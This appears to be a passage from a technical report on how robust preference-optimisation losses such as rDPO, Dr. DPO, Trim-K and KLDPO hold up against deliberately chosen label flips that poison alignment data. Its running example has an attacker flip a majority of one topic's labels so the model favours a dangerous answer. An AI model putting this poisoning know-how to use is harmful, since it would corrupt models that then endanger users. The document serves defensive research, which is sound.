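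The name "robust" might also lead a developer choosing a loss in a training library to think it protects against poisoning, although Hugging Face describes the loss only as robust to "preference noise". Yang and colleagues, who later tested robust losses against deliberately chosen label flips, write that earlier work on robust DPO mainly addressed random noise or changes in the data distribution.

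### Why the protection might carry over

It is still reasonable to argue that a loss designed for noise should help against an attacker, because an attacker who can flip only a few labels adds only a few errors. Reversing 3% of the labels in a dataset where 20% are already wrong raises the error rate to at most 23%. If the new errors behaved like the old ones, the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ in rDPO's bound would rise only from 1.67 to 1.85. A method that copes with 40% random flips seems able to handle another 3%.

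The losses that discount badly fitted pairs offer a more specific reason for hope. Pathmanathan and colleagues' most effective attack flipped the pairs with the largest margins under a model trained on honest labels. Such a model gives these flipped labels the lowest probability. If its margin on a pair is 4 before the attacker flips the label, the flipped label has a weight of 0.98 in DPO, but only 0.12 in FA-DPO and 0.03 in Dr. DPO, with the same settings as before. To avoid this discount, the attacker would have to choose pairs with smaller margins, and flipping those has less influence to begin with.

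The loss can discount a flipped label only if the model has learned the honest preference, and the model can learn that only from the other labels on similar pairs. The loss therefore discounts the attacker's labels as long as honest labels outnumber them among the pairs the attacker has targeted.

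## The case that noise correction fails against chosen flips

Losses that discount badly fitted labels stop helping once most of the labels on a topic are flipped. In the cleaning-products example, an attacker can achieve this by flipping 26 of 1,000 labels. Critics of noise correction argue that no adjustment for an average error rate can undo such a majority, and that rDPO gives it more weight. They rely more on algebra than on experiments. Some of the steps below do not appear in any published source and are marked as worked out here.

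### What the corrections do to the labels

The DPO loss on a pair is the sum of a part that ignores the label and a part that is proportional to the margin:

$$\ell(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(z) + \ell(-z)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}z.$$

A flip turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves the bracket unchanged and reverses the last term. *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* (2016) analyses losses of this kind in general. For such losses, the labels affect training only through the sum of the feature differences as recorded.

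rDPO subtracts a multiple of $z$ from this loss and cDPO adds one. Neither correction touches the bracket, so each only rescales the last term:

$$\text{DPO: } -\tfrac{1}{2}z, \qquad \text{rDPO: } -\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{z}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{cDPO: } -\tfrac{1}{2}(1-2\varepsilon)\,z.$$

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, write rDPO in an equivalent form that shifts the labels and then scales them up by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The comparison with cDPO is this report's own.

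If each label on cleaning products counts as one unit of push towards its recorded winner, random flips at a rate of 3% cut the net push towards the warning from 50 units to 47 on average. They shrink the push on every other subject by the same proportion, so rDPO can restore the push on every subject with one multiplier.

If an attacker flips 30 of the 50 labels, the net push becomes $20 - 30 = -10$ units, while the push on other subjects stays the same. This changes the direction of the total, and multiplying it by a positive number, as rDPO does, cannot restore the original direction. rDPO changes the $-10$ to $-10.6$ at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and to $-25$ at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

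The proof that rDPO is right on average breaks down at the same point. Suppose the label on pair $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of being wrong, but the developer assumes $\varepsilon$ for every pair. The average rDPO loss, worked out here, is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}}] = \ell(z) + \frac{q_i - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z,$$

where $z$ is the margin under the honest label. The error term vanishes if $q_i = \varepsilon$ on every pair. In the attacked dataset, the average flip rate on cleaning products is 0.6 and the rate elsewhere is 0, so at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ the coefficient of $z$ averages $0.61$ on the topic and is $-0.03$ elsewhere. Averaged over all 1,000 pairs, the coefficients still come to exactly zero. The developer has the right error rate for the dataset as a whole, but nearly all of the damage is on one topic.

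### How much each flip gains

In plain DPO, a flip shifts the gradient by $\beta v$. rDPO multiplies this shift by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.06 at $\varepsilon = 0.03$, 1.67 at 0.2 and 2.5 at 0.3. cDPO reduces the shift instead, to 0.4 times its plain DPO size at $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

rDPO amplifies honest labels by the same factor, so it doesn't give the attacker a majority that the flips had not already produced. If 30% of honest labels really are wrong at random, amplification only restores the strength that the errors took away. But the attacker's labels are all wrong on purpose, so they lost no strength to random errors, and rDPO amplifies them anyway.

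Zhou and colleagues prove bounds that contain this factor. They study labels that developers flip at random on purpose, to hide what individual annotators chose. If an adversary then corrupts a share $\alpha$ of the labels, the error in the fitted parameters is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\xi}\cdot\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $\gamma$ shrinks as the largest possible margin grows, and $\xi$ measures how well the data cover the feature direction they cover least. More data shrinks the second term in the brackets toward zero but does not remove the first. The theorem applies to rDPO with a log-linear policy, so rDPO's guarantee of vanishing error does not extend to chosen flips.

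A corrupted share of 3% sounds small, but the bound divides it by $\xi$. If only the 50 cleaning-products pairs involve $v$, and $v$ has length 1, then $\xi$ is at most 0.05 and $\alpha/\xi$ is at least 0.6, which is the share of the topic's labels that the attacker flipped. (This reading of the bound is worked out here.)

If the adversary acts before the random flips, Zhou and colleagues obtain a bound without the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ on $\alpha$. The random flips then dilute the attacker's labels as much as everyone else's, and the correction only restores them to their original strength. A malicious annotator who never makes honest mistakes resembles the worse case, in which the adversary acts after the random flips, because nothing dilutes that person's labels. These are only upper bounds. The researchers conjecture that the extra factor is unavoidable when the data cover every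 feature direction, but suspect that a smaller factor would suffice in their more general result.

Work on private surveys suggests that a better-designed correction would not avoid the amplification. In randomised response, people answer a yes-or-no question but reverse their answer with a known probability, and the analyst scales up the average to compensate. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, point out that the scaling also increases the influence of anyone who lies about the final report. With 1,000 people, answers coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and a reversal rate of 30%, changing 30 reports moves the estimate by 0.15, compared with 0.06 for an ordinary average. They prove that every non-interactive survey method with the same privacy level is vulnerable to a similar degree. To recover a signal that noise has weakened, an estimate has to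 be sensitive to small changes in the reports, including changes made by liars.

That theorem assumes the labels actually contain the noise being corrected for. A developer who sets $\varepsilon = 0.3$ when the labels are mostly correct amplifies the attacker's flips unnecessarily.

### The cleaning-products topic under each loss

Suppose again that the 50 pairs share one feature difference, that no other pair involves it, and that the reference model is neutral. The topic then has one free margin, and each loss fits it separately from the rest of the data. If a share $p$ of the recorded labels favours the warning, setting the gradient to zero gives the following fitted preferences for the warning:

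$$\text{DPO: } p, \qquad \text{rDPO: } \frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{cDPO: } (1-2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon.$$

The table, calculated for this report, applies these formulas to three attack sizes. It also includes Dr. DPO at its default setting of $\beta' = 1$.

| Loss | 20 flips ($p=0.6$) | 30 flips ($p=0.4$) | 40 flips ($p=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% | 40% | 20% |
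| rDPO, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | 61% | 39% | 18% |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | 75% | 25% | towards 0% |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | 59% | 41% | 22% |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon=0.3$ | 54% | 46% | 38% |
| Dr. DPO | towards 100% | towards 0% | towards 0% |

Every loss favours the answer chosen in most of the recorded labels. With 30 flips, neither correction raises the preference for the warning back above one half at any $\varepsilon$ below one half. FA-DPO with a single flip rate fits the same preferences as rDPO, and IPO gives a margin of $-0.1$, which also favours the dangerous answer.

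rDPO amplifies the effect of extra flips. When flips increase from 20 to 30, the warning loses 20 percentage points under DPO, 50 under rDPO at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and 8 under cDPO at the same setting. rDPO does better than DPO while honest labels are the majority, but worse once they aren't.

With 40 flips and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the rDPO formula gives a negative number. The loss then has no minimum, and training keeps pushing the margin towards the dangerous answer for as long as it runs. *SIGUA* (2018) describes a related problem in classifiers, where such corrections can drive the loss of a flexible network below zero and cause overfitting. The margin can also keep growing on an honest topic, since rDPO has no minimum when all 50 labels agree. In practice, early stopping or a penalty on large parameters limits the margin, so the formulas indicate the direction of training more than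 the final margin.

Amplification can also decide which answer wins if something other than the labels favours the warning. Suppose the reference model already prefers the warning with log-odds of 2, a probability of 88%, and $\beta = 1$. The trained model will then prefer the dangerous answer only if the flips push the margin below $-2$. By this report's calculation, that takes 45 flips out of 50 labels with DPO but only 33 with rDPO at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. With cDPO at the same $\varepsilon$, the model would still prefer the warning with probability 76% even if all 50 labels were flipped. The differences shrink when $\beta$ is small, because a given margin then moves the model further from the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the attack takes 28 flips with DPO, 26 with rDPO and 32 with cDPO.

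cDPO's caution has a price. If the reference model had started out equally sure of the dangerous answer, 50 correct labels could not have changed its preference at $\beta = 1$.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, analyse the same choice for classifiers trained on random label errors. They show that corrections like rDPO's amount to negative label smoothing, the opposite of what cDPO does. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, rDPO gives the recorded label a weight of 1.75 and the reversed label $-0.75$, while cDPO gives them 0.7 and 0.3. For errors that are equally likely in both directions, they prove that positive smoothing is best below a certain noise rate and negative smoothing above it. This rule gives a developer with very noisy data good reason to prefer rDPO, but rDPO does worse than cDPO on any topic where the attacker has flipped most of the labels.

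### Two histories, one dataset

If a developer knew that 60% of the labels on cleaning products were flipped, a topic-specific correction would work. Putting $\varepsilon = 0.6$ into the rDPO formula gives $(0.4-0.6)/(1-1.2) = 1$, which is the honest preference. But the developer cannot learn the flip rate from the labels.

The 50 pairs could have ended up with 20 labels for the warning and 30 against in at least two ways. Honest annotators could all have preferred the warning before an attacker flipped 30 labels, or they could have split 20 to 30 with no attack. The prompts, answers and labels can be identical in both cases, so any training method that uses only the dataset produces the same model. The correct rate of preference for the warning is 100% in the first case and 40% in the second. Even a method that aimed for the midpoint, 70%, would be 30 points off in both.

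This argument covers every possible loss, not just the ones in the table. It doesn't apply to random flips that occur at a known rate below one half, because each possible share of honest preferences then produces a different expected share of recorded labels. Given enough pairs, the developer can infer the honest share from the recorded one. A flip budget gives the developer much less information. If all the developer knows is that an attacker flipped at most 30 labels, honest annotators could have preferred the warning in any number of the 50 pairs, from none to all. With a budget of 10, the range is 10 to 30 pairs.

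Cheu and colleagues prove a statistical version of the argument, showing that in private surveys, honest reports from one population cannot be distinguished from manipulated reports from another. Saravanan and colleagues use similar reasoning to show that it is impossible to tell from anonymous labels why annotators disagree.

Tuning $\varepsilon$ on held-out data, as Chowdhury and colleagues recommend, does not solve the problem if the held-out labels come from the same annotators. An attacker who flips labels throughout a topic also flips them in the held-out data, so a model that has learned the dangerous preference looks more accurate there. The developer needs information from outside the dataset, such as a trusted set of comparisons or a record of who supplied each label.

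### Whether other topics can give the attack away

Defenders of noise correction can reply that real models don't learn each topic in isolation. A model trained on honest annotators' preference for warnings about medicines, electricity and gas leaks may apply the same preference to cleaning products. Thirty labels that contradict the general pattern would then look like errors.

How well this works depends on the model's features. Suppose the dataset also contains 200 honestly labelled pairs about other hazards, and that the only relevant feature is whether an answer warns of danger. The warning then wins 220 of 250 comparisons, and DPO fits a preference of 88% on every hazard, including cleaning products. If the model also has a feature specific to cleaning products, and nothing penalises its use, training can fit the topic separately. The preference there falls back to 40%. A penalty on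 large parameters gives a result in between. (These figures are worked out here.)

Theorists have studied the unfavourable case in classifiers. A learner is locally dependent if it bases its decisions about each subpopulation only on examples from that subpopulation. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that if data of size $n$ come from $k$ subpopulations, some attack with at most $n/k$ added examples will probably change what any such learner produces, so more varied data can be attacked with fewer examples. *Fragile Giants* (2024) gives a version of the result for flipped labels and argues that larger models may be more vulnerable because they can memorise more about each subpopulation. Neither theorem covers models that apply what they learn about one topic to others, as language models clearly do to some extent. But a backdoor that Rando and Tramèr trained on murder prompts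 worked poorly on other kinds of harm, so what a model learns from preferences can also stay fairly specific to a topic.

Relying on other topics also assumes that honest preferences follow the general pattern, which they sometimes don't. Honest annotators generally prefer warnings, but they would reject a warning about toxic gas from mixing baking soda with vinegar, because the mixture is harmless. A method that overruled every local majority against warnings would get this case wrong. For many targets, there is no general pattern at all. Honest labels about medicines and electricity, for example, provide no evidence about which brand of detergent a model should recommend.

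### When honest labels look like the errors

Dr. DPO and FA-DPO rely on the model fitting flipped labels worse than correct ones. This is reasonable for random errors, since neural networks tend to fit easy, correctly labelled examples first, as Wei and colleagues note. On an attacked topic, however, the flipped labels are consistent and in the majority, so the model can learn them first and fit the honest labels badly. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason why Dr. DPO can favour poisoned labels, and they later found large failures in experiments with a targeted attack.

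Plain DPO limits how far flipped labels can move the model, and Dr. DPO removes that limit. As a DPO model starts to prefer the dangerous answer, each honest label gains weight and each flipped label loses it. When the model's preference for the warning reaches 40%, the 20 honest labels weigh 0.6 each and the 30 flipped ones weigh 0.4 each. Both sides total 12, so they cancel and the preference stops changing. Dr. DPO at $\beta' = 1$ multiplies each weight by $\sigma(z)$, which makes the weights of honest and flipped labels equal at every margin. The 30 flipped labels then always outweigh the 20 honest ones, so the preference for the warning falls towards zero.

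A smaller $\beta'$ makes the outcome depend on what the model learns first. At $\beta' = 0.5$, once the margin has reached $-2$, each flipped label weighs about seven times as much as an honest one. But the honest labels win, despite being outnumbered 30 to 20, if the margin already corresponds to a preference of more than 60% for the warning when training on the poisoned topic begins. (Both results are this report's own calculations.) A developer could exploit this by training on trusted comparisons first. Unless that or training on other topics raises the margin enough, the attacker wins, because every DPO margin starts at zero, even if the reference model strongly prefers the warning.

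FA-DPO could fail in a different way, because its flip estimates depend on the model's current preferences. A model that has learned the attacker's preference will treat honest labels as likely flips. If the features separate the 20 honest labels from the 30 flipped ones, the estimated flip probability for the honest labels can rise above one half. Training would then reverse those labels, and all 50 pairs would teach the model that the mixture is fine.

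## The case for training against the worst possible flips

FA-DPO and Dr. DPO can fail on an attacked topic because the model they use to assess each label was trained on the same labels. Worst-case methods instead assume that an attacker may have reversed any $K$ labels, and aim to limit how far any such set can move the model. Supporters concede that no loss can recover honest preferences from the labels alone, but argue that a developer can still keep the poisoned model close to the one that honest labels would have produced, whatever the attacker's target.

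### Removing the most influential pairs

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed two worst-case methods for DPO, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K. Both give each pair a score,

$$s_i = \beta\|v_i\|,$$

which is the size of the gradient shift that a flip would cause. Flips don't change the scores, so a developer needs neither trusted labels nor the attacker's target to compute them.

Trim-K works as follows:

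1. Compute $s_i$ for every pair and rank the pairs from highest to lowest.
2. Remove the $K$ pairs with the highest scores.
3. Train with ordinary DPO on the other $N-K$ pairs.

The ranking happens once, before training, and takes little compute. Trim-K removes the pairs on which a flip would have the largest effect, whether or not anyone has flipped their labels.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the $K$ highest-scoring ones. A pair with rank $r \le K$ gets the weight $\exp(-(K+1-r)/\tau)$, and all other pairs keep a weight of 1. The method behaves like Trim-K when $\tau$ is small and like plain DPO when $\tau$ is large. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues used $K = 48{,}000$ out of 160,000 pairs and $\tau = 20{,}000$. The top pair then has a weight of 0.09, and the top 48,000 together keep about 38% of their weight in plain DPO.

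### Harm from the defence and harm from the attack

Removing pairs changes the trained model even if nobody has flipped a label. Yang and colleagues therefore split the error in two. Let $F$ be the average DPO loss on the full dataset with honest labels, $F_G$ the average over the pairs that Trim-K keeps, also with honest labels, and $\tilde F_G$ the loss that the developer actually minimises, which includes any flips among the kept pairs. Then

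$$\nabla \tilde F_G - \nabla F = \underbrace{(\nabla F_G - \nabla F)}_{\text{harm from trimming}} + \underbrace{(\nabla \tilde F_G - \nabla F_G)}_{\text{surviving attack}}.$$

Write $s_{(j)}$ for the $j$-th highest score and $\delta = s_{(K+1)}$ for the highest score left after trimming. For every set of at most $K$ flips,

$$\|\nabla \tilde F_G - \nabla F\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{harm from trimming}} + \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}.$$

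Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, of which 30 have a score of 2 and the rest a score of 0.5. In plain DPO, 30 flips can shift the average gradient by up to $30 \times 2/1000 = 0.060$. After Trim-K with $K=30$, they can shift it by at most $30 \times 0.5/970 \approx 0.015$, about a quarter as much. But the bound on the harm from trimming is 0.075, which brings the total bound to 0.090.

The guarantee is therefore worse than plain DPO's for every dataset. Flipping $K$ labels can shift the gradient of plain DPO by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}/N$, and the bound on the harm from trimming contains that same sum. Trimming can still help in practice. Its real harm is far below the bound if the removed pairs would have taught the model much the same as the remaining ones. A developer can't check whether this is the case, because the real harm depends on the honest labels. If all pairs have the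 same score, trimming doesn't weaken the attack at all.

Yang and colleagues note that the bounds do not rank the methods. Although Soft-Trim-K keeps more of the honest data than Trim-K, its guarantee is not always better, because it also keeps more of any flips among the highest-scoring pairs.

### From the gradient to the trained model

A small error in the gradient can add up over thousands of training steps. On a flat loss, a constant error $b$ moves the parameters by $\eta\|b\|$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size, so the gap between the poisoned and honest models grows as long as training continues. On a curved loss, each step also shrinks the existing gap by a factor of $1-\eta\mu$, where $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature. If $\Delta$ bounds the gradient error, Yang and colleagues show that the two sets of parameters are never more than $\Delta/\mu$ apart. The KL divergence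 between the two policies is then at most $\frac12(\Delta/\mu)^2$.

The curvature bound is

$$\mu = \beta^2\, c\, \lambda_{\min},$$

where $c$ is the smallest value of $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$ that any kept pair can reach during training, and $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how much the kept pairs vary along the feature direction they cover least. Both factors can be tiny. The main experiment used $\beta = 1$ and 384 features. If the pairs vary along all 384, $\mu$ cannot exceed $1/384$, because $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)$ is at most $1/4$ and each $v_i$ has length at most 2. A gradient error of 0.01 then allows the parameters to move by 3.8 or more. The reference model's entire parameter vector had a length of only about 2.3.

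To increase the curvature, Yang and colleagues add a quadratic pull towards the starting model, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$. If training stays within a distance $R$ of the starting model, the bound becomes

$$\frac{\Delta + \lambda R}{\mu + \lambda}.$$

The pull weakens the effect of surviving flips, but it also limits what the model learns from honest labels, which is why $\lambda R$ appears in the numerator. The bound is a weighted average of $\Delta/\mu$ and $R$, so the pull improves it only if $\Delta/\mu$ was larger than $R$, and can't bring it below $R$. Two models within $R$ of the same starting point are at most $2R$ apart even without the pull. In this form, a pull that improves the bound can therefore at best halve that $2R$ limit.

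The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, and its feature vectors have length at most 1.
- The honest and poisoned training runs start from the same parameters, use the whole dataset at every step, take small enough steps, and stay within $R$ of the reference model.
- The kept pairs vary along every direction in which training moves the parameters.
- The attacker only flips labels. Someone who can rewrite answers can change $v_i$, and with it the score.
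- $K$ is at least the true number of flips. If it is too small, the guarantee lapses, and if it is too large, the method discards more honest data than necessary.

A developer could base $K$ on the number of labels that one annotator supplies. For HH-RLHF, guarding against one typical annotator in the most prolific group would require a $K$ of about 4% of the data.

### How error grows with the corrupted share

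Other theorists have asked how fast the error must grow as an attacker corrupts more of the data. Zhou and colleagues consider an adversary who inspects the whole dataset and then changes at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels to any value, which is equivalent to a flip budget of $K = \alpha N$.

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) assume a stronger attacker, who can also rewrite the items that annotators compared. Their method first filters out pairs with abnormal features. It then fits a reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood, which alternates between keeping the share $1-\alpha$ of pairs that the current model fits best and refitting the model to those pairs. If the data cover some features poorly, the method then collects all the reward models that fit the data almost as well as this one, and chooses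 a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them.

The results depend heavily on coverage. Even coverage means that the compared answers vary along every feature. Weaker conditions require enough variation only in the directions that matter for the policy the developer wants to find. The last column of the table shows how much of the corruption error would remain if the corrupted share fell from 4% to 1%.

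| Analysis | Attacker controls | Coverage | Growth of error | Error left at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels | Even | $\alpha$ | 25% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels | Weaker | $\sqrt{\alpha}$ | 50% |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and compared items | Even | $\alpha\, e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}}$ | 36% |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and compared items | Weaker, relative condition number | $\alpha^{1/4}$ | 71% |
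| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and compared items | Weaker, generalised coverage ratio | $\sqrt{\alpha}$ | 50% |

Zhou and colleagues also find an error in Mandal and colleagues' proof for even coverage. The error hid a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible margin and is about 150 when that margin is 5.

Earlier work on reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards proved that, in the worst case, every method has an error at least proportional to $\alpha$, however much data it has. Zhou and colleagues argue that this limit also applies to preference data, since learning from comparisons is at least as hard as learning from rewards. The limit exists because, as with the two histories of the cleaning-products dataset, an attacker can make one honest population look like another if the two differ on a share $\alpha$ of the labels. Under even coverage, error that grows in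 proportion to $\alpha$ is therefore the best possible. Under weaker coverage, the proven upper bound grows with $\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is still above the lower limit of $\alpha$.

Under even coverage, plain training already achieves the best possible growth rate. Without privacy noise, the loss that Zhou and colleagues analyse is the ordinary DPO loss, with no trimming. Against an attacker who only flips labels, a special loss can still reduce the constant in front of $\alpha$, but it can't improve the rate. Trim-K's bound is consistent with this, since it also grows roughly in proportion to the flipped share and is never lower than the bound for plain DPO.

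Trimmed maximum likelihood has the same weakness as Dr. DPO, because it relies on the labels that fit best. In the cleaning-products example with 30 flips, removing the 30 flipped labels leaves a dataset without contradictions, but so does removing the 20 honest labels on the topic and any 10 others. The algorithm initially favors neither option, so it would probably learn the flipped labels first, because they are the majority, and then discard the honest ones.

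Mandal and colleagues' guarantee for even coverage does not apply to this case because it requires the coverage constant to be at least five times the corrupted share. If the topic's feature difference has length 1, coverage is at most 0.05, so the guarantee holds only if the attacker corrupts at most 10 of the 1,000 pairs, too few for a majority on the topic. The guarantee with the $\alpha^{1/4}$ rate needs less coverage, but the required number of pairs grows as $d^5/\alpha^3$, which for 384 features and a corrupted share of 3% is about $3 \times 10^{17}$, before constants. Mandal and colleagues tested their method only in preliminary grid-world simulations and left language models to future work.

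### Cancelling the influence of badly wrong labels

When a label contradicts the honest preference strongly enough, Hölder-DPO, by Fujisawa and colleagues, aims to eliminate its effect on the trained model rather than just limit it.

Statisticians measure such effects with the influence function, the rate at which the trained parameters move when a small share $\alpha$ of bad examples enters the data:

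$$\mathrm{IF} = \left|\frac{\partial \theta^*(\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\right|_{\alpha=0}.$$

An example's influence is bounded if it stays below some limit however wrong the example is, and redescending if it falls back to zero as the example becomes more wrong. In plain DPO, the weight of a flipped label approaches 1 as the honest model becomes more confident in the opposite label, so its influence is bounded but not redescending. The weight approaches $1-\varepsilon$ in cDPO and $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$ in rDPO.

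Up to a constant factor, the practical form of Hölder-DPO has the loss

$$\ell_{\text{Hölder}}(z) = -(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(z)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(z)^{1+\gamma},$$

which gives a pair the gradient weight $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(z)^{\gamma}\sigma(-z)^2$. At the default of $\gamma = 2$, the weight is 0.375 when the model has no preference, 0.066 when it disagrees with the label by a margin of 2, and 0.002 when it disagrees by 4.

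Fujisawa and colleagues model the poisoned data as a mixture in which a share $1-\alpha$ comes from honest labelling and a share $\alpha$, below one half, comes from a distribution of flipped pairs. They assume that a correctly trained model would give the flipped labels a probability close to zero. This assumption is reasonable if honest preferences are strong, but it fails for close calls, where either label is plausible.

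The same assumption lets the method estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. After the researchers randomly flipped 40% of the labels on film reviews, Hölder-DPO at its default setting estimated that only 24% were flipped, but 93% of the labels it flagged had been flipped. It estimated that about a quarter of the original labels in HH-RLHF were wrong.

Fujisawa and colleagues object that the guarantees of rDPO and Dr. DPO only bound the error in the parameters, and that these bounds get worse as the share of wrong labels rises. In their view, a truly robust method would recover the clean data distribution even when much of the data is wrong. But when an attacker chooses which labels to flip, the lower limit on the error means that no method can do this. Hölder-DPO can aim for it only because it assumes that flipped labels look improbable.

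The Hölder-DPO paper also seems to be mistaken in claiming that Dr. DPO is not redescending. Its general formula for the influence assumes a loss that averages over separate pairs, but Dr. DPO's loss does not. The weight that Dr. DPO gives a pair, proportional to $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}\sigma(-z)$, falls to zero as the model's disagreement with the label grows, so the two methods are more alike than the criticism implies.

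Hölder-DPO also fails in the same way as Dr. DPO. At $\gamma = 2$, it weights accepted and rejected labels equally, as Dr. DPO does at $\beta' = 1$, so if most labels on the cleaning-products topic are flipped, the model learns the flipped preference. The redescending property doesn't prevent this because it describes how the first few bad labels affect a model that has already learned the honest preferences. It doesn't guarantee robustness to every set of $K$ flips, and Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method only on random flips.

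### Training for different users

Distributionally robust optimisation looks like a natural defence because it trains against an imagined adversary. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, minimise the DPO loss on the least favourable data distribution $P$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P_0$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\, D(P, P_0) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(z)\big].$$

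WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability between examples to turn one distribution into the other. KLDPO uses the KL divergence.

The researchers designed WDPO and KLDPO for a problem in which every label may be correct. People in different regions and cultures want different things from a model, and preferences change over time, so a dataset can represent its annotators accurately and still misrepresent later users. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated it on preferences that had shifted towards anger. DPO's performance fell sharply, while WDPO and KLDPO remained stable.

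In practice, WDPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss if small changes in the data would change the loss a lot. KLDPO weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell(z)/\tau}$, where $\ell(z)$ is the pair's loss and $\tau$ is a temperature setting, so the pairs the model fits worst count most. This weighting is sensible if a badly fitted pair represents people whom the dataset underrepresents. But if the pair has a flipped label, the weighting amplifies the error, whereas Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO would suppress it.

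On a topic with its own free margin, KLDPO divides the log-odds that DPO would fit by $1 + 1/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$, a value that Xu, Vemuri and colleagues used for a one-billion-parameter model, flipping 30 of the 50 labels leaves the preference for the warning at 49%, compared with 40% under DPO. Like cDPO, KLDPO weakens the attacker's majority without reversing it. If 3 of the labels are wrong, it reduces the preference from 94% to 56%, so a few honest mistakes can prevent the model from learning a clear safety rule.

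KLDPO's guarantee doesn't cover label flips either. Every distribution within a finite KL divergence of a dataset only reweights the examples in that dataset. If an attacker has flipped a pair's label, the dataset doesn't contain that pair with its honest label. A large enough Wasserstein distance would include the honest dataset, but WDPO's practical approximation assumes a distance that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset size $n$ grows. The distance needed to cover a fixed share of chosen flips doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

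The guarantees for both methods also require more data. With $n$ preference pairs, the proven bound on their parameter error, measured from the best distributionally robust policy, shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for plain DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs instead of 4. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could prove the same rate as for plain DPO.

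### Containing an attack without undoing it

The main objection to worst-case training is that a model can stay within its guarantee and still do what the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker flips 30 of the 50 cleaning-products labels and the developer uses Trim-K with the correct $K = 30$. If those 50 pairs have the highest scores in the dataset, Trim-K removes 30 of them. It ignores the labels, so if it breaks ties at random, an average of 12 of the remaining 20 labels are flipped, and the model usually still prefers the dangerous answer. If the 50 pairs have lower scores than at least 30 others, Trim-K removes 30 unflipped pairs on other subjects and leaves every flip in place. Both outcomes are within the guarantee because it limits the average gradient over the whole dataset, and one small topic has little effect on that average.

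The defence also has a drawback when there is no attack, because Trim-K removes the pairs whose two answers differ most in their features, and these often contain the most information about what people prefer. At equal margins, a pair adds curvature to the loss in proportion to $\|v_i\|^2$. In the earlier example with 30 pairs scoring 2 and 970 scoring 0.5, the top 3% of pairs supply a third of the total curvature. Removing them can lower $\mu$ and so weaken the guarantee that trimming was meant to provide.

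A defender of trimming could reply that having no labels on a topic may be better than having labels an attacker controls. If the 50 cleaning-products pairs have the highest scores and the developer sets $K$ to 50 instead of 30, Trim-K removes them all. The model then keeps the reference model's preference on the topic, unless training on other subjects changes it. This protects users if the reference model already preferred the warning. If it didn't, Trim-K has removed the 20 honest labels that could have helped correct it.

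## What happens when robust losses are tested under attack

Theory does not settle how much damage well-chosen flips do in practice or whether a robust loss reduces it, and few researchers have measured either. The most direct test, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026 together with Trim-K, uses a small linear model. Two other groups have attacked full language models trained with robust losses, but one added a trigger to the prompts and the other used an artificial task.

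### Flipping 30% of the labels

Yang and colleagues trained policies on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. A small frozen embedding model turned each prompt and answer into 384 features, and training adjusted only the weights of a log-linear policy. They tried three ways of choosing 48,000 labels to flip:

- Random flips: any 48,000 pairs, picked by chance.
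- Top-impact flips: the 48,000 pairs whose answers differ most in their features. These are exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes.
- Targeted flips: pairs picked by the greedy search that Yang and colleagues had developed in May 2026, which steers training towards a chosen policy. The target here was the mirror image of the policy that honest labels produce. It lies equally far from the reference model, in the opposite direction.

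Each method's score measures how far its policy ended up from the clean policy, which is plain DPO trained on the original labels. The score is the KL divergence between the probabilities that the two policies assign to 100 candidate answers, averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts. A score of 0 means the policies are identical. At 0.289, the tested policy assigns the answers that the clean policy favours about 75% of the probability they have under the clean policy, as a geometric average. At 1.079, it assigns them about 34%.

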